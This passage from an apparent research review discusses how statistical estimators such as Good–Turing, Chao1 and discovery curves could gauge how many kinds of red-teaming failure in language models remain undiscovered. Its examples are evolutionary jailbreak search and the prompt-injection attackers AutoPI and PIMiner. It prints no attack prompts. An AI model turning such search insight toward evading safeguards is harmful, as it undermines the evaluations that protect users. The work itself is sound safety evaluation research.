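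Some of these hidden failures may be errors by the judge, which agreed with a human reviewer on only 80% of 200 responses. Small error rates add up over 150 tries, or over the many candidates in a search. For Gemma, one wrong flag in about 4,000 safe responses would produce the whole 3.8%, if the errors were independent. Human review of the flagged responses would show how many are real.

This result suggests that an evolutionary search can miss failures if it discards prompts after one response. A prompt that produces a new kind of failure in one response out of 50 will usually get a low score at first, and the search will drop it before the failure appears. Testing every prompt 150 times would cost too much, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to predict which of the apparently safe prompts were worth testing further. The top tenth of its ranking contained 25% of Qwen's hidden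 failures and 19% of Gemma's.

Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures did almost as well for Qwen. This makes the extra testing easy to target, but it also suggests that many of the hidden failures are of familiar kinds. A search for new kinds would have to use some of its repeated tests on prompts unlike any that have failed before.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of classes found against the number of failures examined. To draw one, a researcher takes random subsamples of several sizes from the classified failures, say 25, 50, 100 and 150 out of 200, and averages the number of classes found at each size. If the curve has flattened, more failures of the same sort will add few new classes.

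The slope at the end of the curve equals the Good–Turing estimate, because removing one failure at random from the full sample loses a class with probability f₁/n. In the example, the curve is rising by 3 classes per 100 failures at that point. Extending the curve far beyond the data is risky. Favaro and colleagues note that a classical formula for doing so can give impossible results once the extra sample is larger than the original.

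A curve can also keep rising for decades. Hajič and Moss estimated that a database of Gregorian chant contained at most 56% of the chants for the Divine Office, the daily cycle of prayer. Between 1993 and 2020, the proportion of newly catalogued chants that were new to the database stayed at about 5%. Because that rate showed no sign of falling, they concluded that the database's true coverage is probably lower than the estimate.

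They plotted the chants in the order people catalogued them. For an evolutionary search, it would be useful to plot the failures both in the order they were found and in shuffled order. If the search kept sampling from the same distribution, the two curves should look alike. A sudden rise late in the chronological curve would mean that the search had reached a new region of prompts, and that estimates from the earlier part were too low.

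Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Architecture of Errors* that research on language-model errors lacks discovery curves. Published taxonomies list roughly 8 to 20 categories of error, drawn from between 10,000 and 300,000 failures. Each taxonomy gives only one count, taken at the end of one study, so these small numbers don't show that models fail in only a few ways. Arbuzov and colleagues write that the counts "are not discovery curves". They say the missing test is to count the kinds of error found in subsamples from a single, fixed use of a model.

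Arbuzov and colleagues propose that the number of known kinds of failure grows with the logarithm of the number of failures. At the rate they use for planning, finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures. The logarithmic relationship is an assumption fitted to the endpoints of a few studies, and the researchers who wrote the taxonomies also chose how many categories to have. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this by separating the failures themselves, the labels people give them, the underlying kinds and the repairs. A discovery curve shows only the number of labels, so it may flatten because people have stopped creating new ones.

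### Nearby uses, and a possible test

No published study appears to have used Good–Turing, Chao1 or capture-recapture to estimate unseen failure classes in the red teaming of language models, though several studies come close. Theodoro cites an earlier use of capture-recapture to judge how complete a language model's security audit of a web application was, treating each angle of the audit as one capture. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) estimates how many new meanings would appear if a model kept answering a question after its first 15 answers. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a model can name but has not yet named, and warns that plain Good–Turing estimates vary widely between samples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the idea to the conditions a deployed system will meet, and also counts those with too few examples for a reliable prediction.

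Red-teaming studies have used related statistics for other purposes. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots discovery curves that show the chance of having broken a given harmful task after a certain number of strategies. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts the chance of at least one success in N attempts. Neither estimates how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered.

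The AutoPI data would be a good test of the estimators because the answer is partly known. In the comparison of equal samples, 98 AutoPI successes typically missed about eight of the techniques that full AutoPI eventually used, so its discovery curve was still rising at that point, while PIMiner's had nearly flattened. Researchers could apply Chao2 to many samples of 98 successes and check how often the estimated minimum was at or below the number of techniques that each attacker eventually used. AutoPI works through a list instead of breeding prompts, so a good result would not show that the estimators work for evolutionary search. If they did poorly, though, that would be a strong reason not to use them on failure classes, where nobody has the full list to check them against.
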